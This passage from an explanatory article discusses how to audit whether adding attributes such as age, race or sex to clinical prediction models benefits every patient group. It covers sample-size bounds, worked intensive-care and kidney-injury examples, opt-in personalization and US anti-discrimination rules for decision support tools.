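A minimax bound of this kind proves that every test does badly on some pair of data distributions, but a test may still do well on a particular hospital's patients. An auditor who knows nothing about the distribution cannot rule out the bad pair, which is why Monteiro Paes and colleagues always add the condition "without further assumptions".

A dataset that meets the minimum sample size may still be too small for an audit to succeed. The bound describes one hard case, and there may be harder ones. The simple formulas also assume that all groups are the same size, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe as the best case because the smallest group otherwise dominates the error. In the income data, the largest group is 60 times the size of the smallest. The theorem therefore does not rule out a dataset with 22,000 records and one attribute, but it does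 not show that the dataset is large enough.

Real data can be much easier than the hard case, in which the two models disagree about every person. In an unharmed group, where neither model has an advantage, each is then wrong half the time, and no hospital would consider using models that inaccurate. If both models have error rates of about 20%, they can disagree on at most about 40% of people, which makes the random error in each group's gain smaller.

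The estimation experiments support the same conclusion. On the enlarged income, HSLS and COMPAS datasets, the observed squared error was close to the lower limit and sometimes below it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that real distributions are not far from the worst one. But the true worst-case error could be many times the lower limit, since the upper limit is more than 16 times as large. The results are therefore better evidence that these datasets were easier than the worst case.

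## Auditing a clinical or risk model with the data at hand

Real models agree about most patients, so an auditor can plan a smaller study than the worst case requires. The auditor first decides how large a gain is worth having and which groups the audit will cover.

### Choosing the threshold gain

Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that an auditor can set ε high enough to cover the burden of providing the information. A gain is easier to weigh against that burden when it is expressed in patients. If accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, one more prediction is correct for every 20 people who disclose the attribute. At 1 point it takes 100 people, and at 0.2 points it takes 500. Asking 500 people to have a biopsy for one more correct prediction would be hard to defend, but 500 may be acceptable if the attribute is age and the clinic already has it on file.

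A larger ε also makes the audit easier, but Cornelis and colleagues say the choice should depend on practical value, not on what the dataset can support. An auditor who raises ε from 1 point to 5 to reduce the data needed will probably reject a model that gives every group a 2-point gain, even if the attribute costs nothing to collect.

### Fixing the groups in advance

The auditor should write down the attributes, the age bands and the error measure before calculating any gains. Otherwise, they can easily redraw a boundary until a group with a loss is merged into one with a gain.

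A single run also doesn't reliably show which group is worst off. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, repeatedly audited models that predict income, employment and similar outcomes from US census survey data, with groups defined by race and sex. When two runs differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of people, the group with the lowest accuracy differed 58% of the time.

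An audit's result can also depend on how the data are split. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, ask whether tailoring treatments to patients works better on average than giving everyone the best single treatment. In data from a depression trial, their test, which combines many random splits, found no significant benefit. A simpler test that splits the data once, into training and evaluation halves, found a significant benefit in 8% of random splits. An auditor should therefore fix the split in advance or average the results over many splits.

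### Planning the sample

Suppose the two models disagree on a share q of every group. In the harmless case, each model is right in half of the disagreements. In the harmful case, one group loses ε, so only the generic model is right for a share (q + ε)/2 of that group, and only the personalized model for (q − ε)/2. With these probabilities, ε² in the tightened bound becomes ε²/q:

average error ≥ ½ × [1 − (1 / 2√d) × √((1 + ε²/q)^m − 1)]

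This is a special case of a theorem by Cornelis and colleagues, but the figures in the rest of this subsection are new, unpublished calculations.

At q = 10%, each record carries about ten times as much information as in the published hard case. With 50,000 records, ε = 1 point and a maximum average error of 25%, this raises the number of yes-or-no attributes that the bound does not rule out from one to four. With 8 billion records, the number rises from 16 to 19. The gain is only three attributes in both cases because each new attribute doubles the number of groups, so three more multiply it by eight.

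A sample size that the bound does not rule out may still be too small. With eight groups, ε = 1 point and q = 10%, 25,000 people per group is enough if the auditor approves the model only when every group's estimated gain is above ε/2, or half a point. The standard error of each estimated gain is then √(0.10/25,000), or 0.2 points, so the cut-off is 2.5 standard errors from both 0 and ε. A group with no true gain passes about 0.6% of the time. If all eight groups truly gain 1 point, the chance that at least one falls below the cut-off is at most about 5%.

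This audit needs 200,000 people, while the bound rules out only datasets smaller than about 17,600. For other values, the same reasoning gives 25q/ε² people per group:

| Threshold gain | Disagreement rate | People per group | Total for eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 12,500 | 100,000 |
| 1 point | 10% | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 point | 20% | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 points | 10% | 6,250 | 50,000 |
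| 5 points | 10% | 1,000 | 8,000 |

An auditor can measure q, the share of people on whom the two models disagree, by running both on existing records, without knowing any outcomes. If the models disagree on only 3% of a group, the group's gain cannot exceed 3 points, so it cannot meet a threshold of 5 points. The audit then needs outcomes only for the people on whom the models disagree, about 20,000 of the 200,000.

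### The intensive care example

Few hospitals have 200,000 suitable records. Cornelis and colleagues examine a more typical case, using the neural network that predicts whether an intensive care stay will exceed three days. Their data come from MIMIC-III, a collection of critical care records from one large hospital, and they set ε at 0.2 points. The standard errors in the table assume that the models disagree on 10% of patients, because the paper does not report the actual rate.

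| Group | Patients | Gain from adding age and race (points) | Standard error if q = 10% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.63 | 0.3 |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | +0.44 | 0.9 |
| Nonwhite, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.26 | 0.6 |
| Nonwhite, 18 to 45 | 696 | −2.16 | 1.2 |
| All patients | 13,337 | +0.26 | 0.3 |

Cornelis and colleagues find that every test at this threshold has an average error above 40% in the worst case, and conclude that a practitioner would probably keep the generic model. Allowing for agreement between the models lowers the bound only slightly. With these group sizes, it falls from about 49% if the models disagree on everyone to 45% if they disagree on 10% of people. A difference of 0.2 points is smaller than every standard error in the table, and even the overall gain is about one standard error above zero.

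But this limit applies to differences of 0.2 points, and the estimated loss for younger nonwhite patients is ten times as large. After a correction for four comparisons, that loss would be statistically significant if the models' predictions differed for 5% of the group, but not if they differed for 10%. Even at 10%, a true gain of 1 point would produce a result this bad only about 0.4% of the time. An auditor who had set ε at 1 point could therefore conclude from this group alone that the model misses its target. Showing that a model meets the target requires good evidence about every group, and the dataset is far too small for that.

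The version that predicts length of stay did better. The smallest gain for any group was a reduction of 0.0021 in mean squared error, just above the chosen ε of 0.002, and the lower limit on the average error was under 5%. Cornelis and colleagues found no barrier to testing and concluded that personalization helps every group.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The limit applies to the best possible test, so a low value doesn't show how often this particular test is wrong. The paper's test accepts any estimate above ε without allowing for random error, and the margin here was 0.0001. The largest group also has the most influence on the formula. If the formula gives 5% for all four groups together, and individual gains vary equally in each, applying it to the smallest group alone gives about 34%.

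### What to do when the data are too few

The simplest remedy is to use fewer groups. Removing a yes-or-no attribute from the model doubles the average group size but loses any accuracy the attribute added. Merging groups only in the audit, while the model still treats them differently, can hide a loss. In the intensive care data, one group of younger patients, white or nonwhite, gains 0.44 points and the other loses 2.16, but combining them shows only a loss of 0.54.

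Collecting extra records from small groups avoids this problem if those groups contain enough people. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, collecting 25,000 records requires a population of 2.5 million patients. The auditor must also reweight the enlarged sample to calculate overall accuracy, because its mix of groups no longer matches that of the hospital's patients.

A hierarchical statistical model makes better use of the existing records by pulling uncertain estimates toward the average. If true gains vary between groups with a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimate for younger nonwhite patients at q = 10% moves from −2.16 points to about −0.7. Such estimates are more accurate on average, but they depend on the assumption that groups resemble one another. If one group differs from the rest, the model will understate that group's loss.

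The developer can also keep the generic model, either for everyone or only for the groups that personalization seems to harm. Suriyakumar and colleagues favor the second approach because it removes the measured losses and keeps the other groups' gains. But it doesn't help a patient who has already had a biopsy to find out which group she belongs to. The auditor also needs fresh records to check the result, since choosing the better model for each group on one dataset exaggerates the gains.

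### Letting patients choose

Joren, Nagpal and colleagues propose letting patients decide whether to disclose personal information in *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023). Their system shows people the estimated gain from disclosing an attribute, and anyone who declines gets a prediction at least as accurate, on average, as the generic model's. Developers remove a request for information unless a statistical test finds that it improves accuracy for the people asked. In an intensive care model, for example, patients under 30 with HIV would gain nothing by also reporting their age, so the system does not ask for it.

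They tested the idea on six clinical datasets, assuming that people disclose information only when they gain from it. In five of the six, a conventional personalized model did significantly worse than the generic model for at least one group. The simplest opt-in system, which offers a choice between those two models, did not do significantly worse than the generic model for any group. More elaborate systems, which choose from many models for each group, had lower overall error but still did significantly worse for one group in one dataset. For sleep apnea, the chance to opt out reduced error only from 29.1% to 28.9%, while the additional models brought it down to 24.1%, so most of the improvement came from better models rather than from consent.

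Letting people opt in does not solve the auditor's problem, because the system must still estimate the gain it shows to each group. Joren and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates soon become unreliable as the number of groups grows. They also warn that developers cannot safely update the estimates with records collected after launch, because those records will leave out people who declined to opt in. They have not studied how well patients understand the estimated gains.

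### A weaker guarantee for very many groups

With thousands of groups, an auditor may have to accept a weaker guarantee. The 2023 paper on multi-group fairness by Monteiro Paes and colleagues uses conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, to average the largest gaps between a group's results and the average over all groups, instead of taking only the single largest gap. With 1,000 equally weighted groups and α = 0.9, the measure is the average of the 100 largest gaps.

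Testing whether this average is zero or at least ε takes a number of records proportional to √d instead of d, if ε and α stay fixed. The test needs fewer records because it compares pairs of people from the same group, which doesn't require an accurate estimate for any one group. If groups differ, the results of these pairs match more often than those of random pairs. A random sample starts to contain same-group pairs at around √d records. If the auditor can pick groups at random and recruit two people from each, the number of records needed does not depend on d.

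That second method works only with a very large number of groups. The data it needs grow as 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million at ε = 1 point, before multiplying by a constant. The theorem also requires every group to have a weight below 1 in 10,000 even at ε = 10 points, so the method doesn't help with a clinical model that has eight groups.

The test can also miss harm to a few groups. If one of the worst 100 groups has a gap of 20 points and the other 99 have none, the average gap is only 0.2 points. Monteiro Paes and colleagues accept that the test may miss rare groups, and recommend using the largest α the data can support.

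The test also measures something different from the BoP. If personalization lowered every group's accuracy by 2 points and left them all equally accurate, there would be no gaps to find. The theorems cover results that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a prediction is correct, whereas a person's gain can be −1, 0 or 1. Auditing gains with this method would therefore need a new proof.

### Race and sex in clinical equations

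Race and sex are usually already on file, so the main concern is what the model does with them. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' model of death from acute kidney injury, four of the six groups gained from adding both attributes:

| Group | Error rate with race and sex | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.5% | +3.5 |
| White women | 21.9% | +2.0 |
| Other women | 20.4% | +6.6 |
| Black men | 29.4% | −2.7 |
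| White men | 21.9% | +8.1 |
| Other men | 25.3% | −1.9 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe both losses as statistically significant, but the test set held only a fifth of the 2,066 patients, an average of about 69 per group. In a group of that size, 2.7 points is about two patients. The paper's text also gives a range of gains, −5.2 to +6.8 points, that differs from the one in its table. These figures are therefore a better reason to collect more data than to draw conclusions about race in kidney care.

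They recommend including race in a clinical model only when there is evidence that it helps. Even then, they caution, race may stand in for social conditions and draw attention away from them. Hospitals would still need to record race to check the model's performance, and should tell patients why. The audit should count missed cases as well as overall errors, since the two moved in opposite directions for Black patients in the Boston model of hospital admissions.

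US hospitals also have a legal duty to look for such problems. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal funds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) requires these programs to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using the tools. The Department of Health and Human Services counts formulas, equations and calculators as decision support tools, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, so the rule covers simple risk scores as well as neural networks. The requirement took effect on May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

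Both duties were still in the regulations in February 2026, but it is unclear how actively the department will enforce them. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* pointed to changed priorities, a reorganization and the removal of online guidance. In June 2026, the department said it would not enforce parts of the 2024 rule that a federal court had struck down. Those parts concern gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination* (2026), not decision support tools.

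The two duties set no accuracy threshold and do not require proof that every group benefits. A list of each group's gain, with its uncertainty, would be a sensible part of a hospital's efforts. The list could not rule out discrimination, because these gains do not measure gaps between groups.

### When a benefit cannot be verified

Failure to verify that a model benefits every group is not evidence that it harms any of them. A small audit will usually fail to confirm a gain of 1 point whether the true effect is a gain of 2 points or a loss of 2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the decision to deploy a model becomes difficult when the BoP cannot be estimated precisely. This is more modest than a strict reading of the limits, under which hospitals should stop using any model whose benefit to every group cannot be verified.

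Dropping an attribute can also hurt a group. If the kidney figures are right, going back to the generic model would raise the error rate by 8.1 points for white men and by 3.5 points for Black women, who already have the highest error rate. Showing that the change would hurt no group requires the same comparison between the two models, so it takes as much data as verifying the personalized model.

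The default should therefore depend on how much of a burden it is for the patient to provide the attribute. If it requires a biopsy or a sensitive disclosure, the developer should have to show that using it brings a gain before asking for it. If it is already on file, the hospital can reasonably use whichever model has the better estimated performance for each group, publish the uncertainty, and revise the choice as outcomes accumulate.
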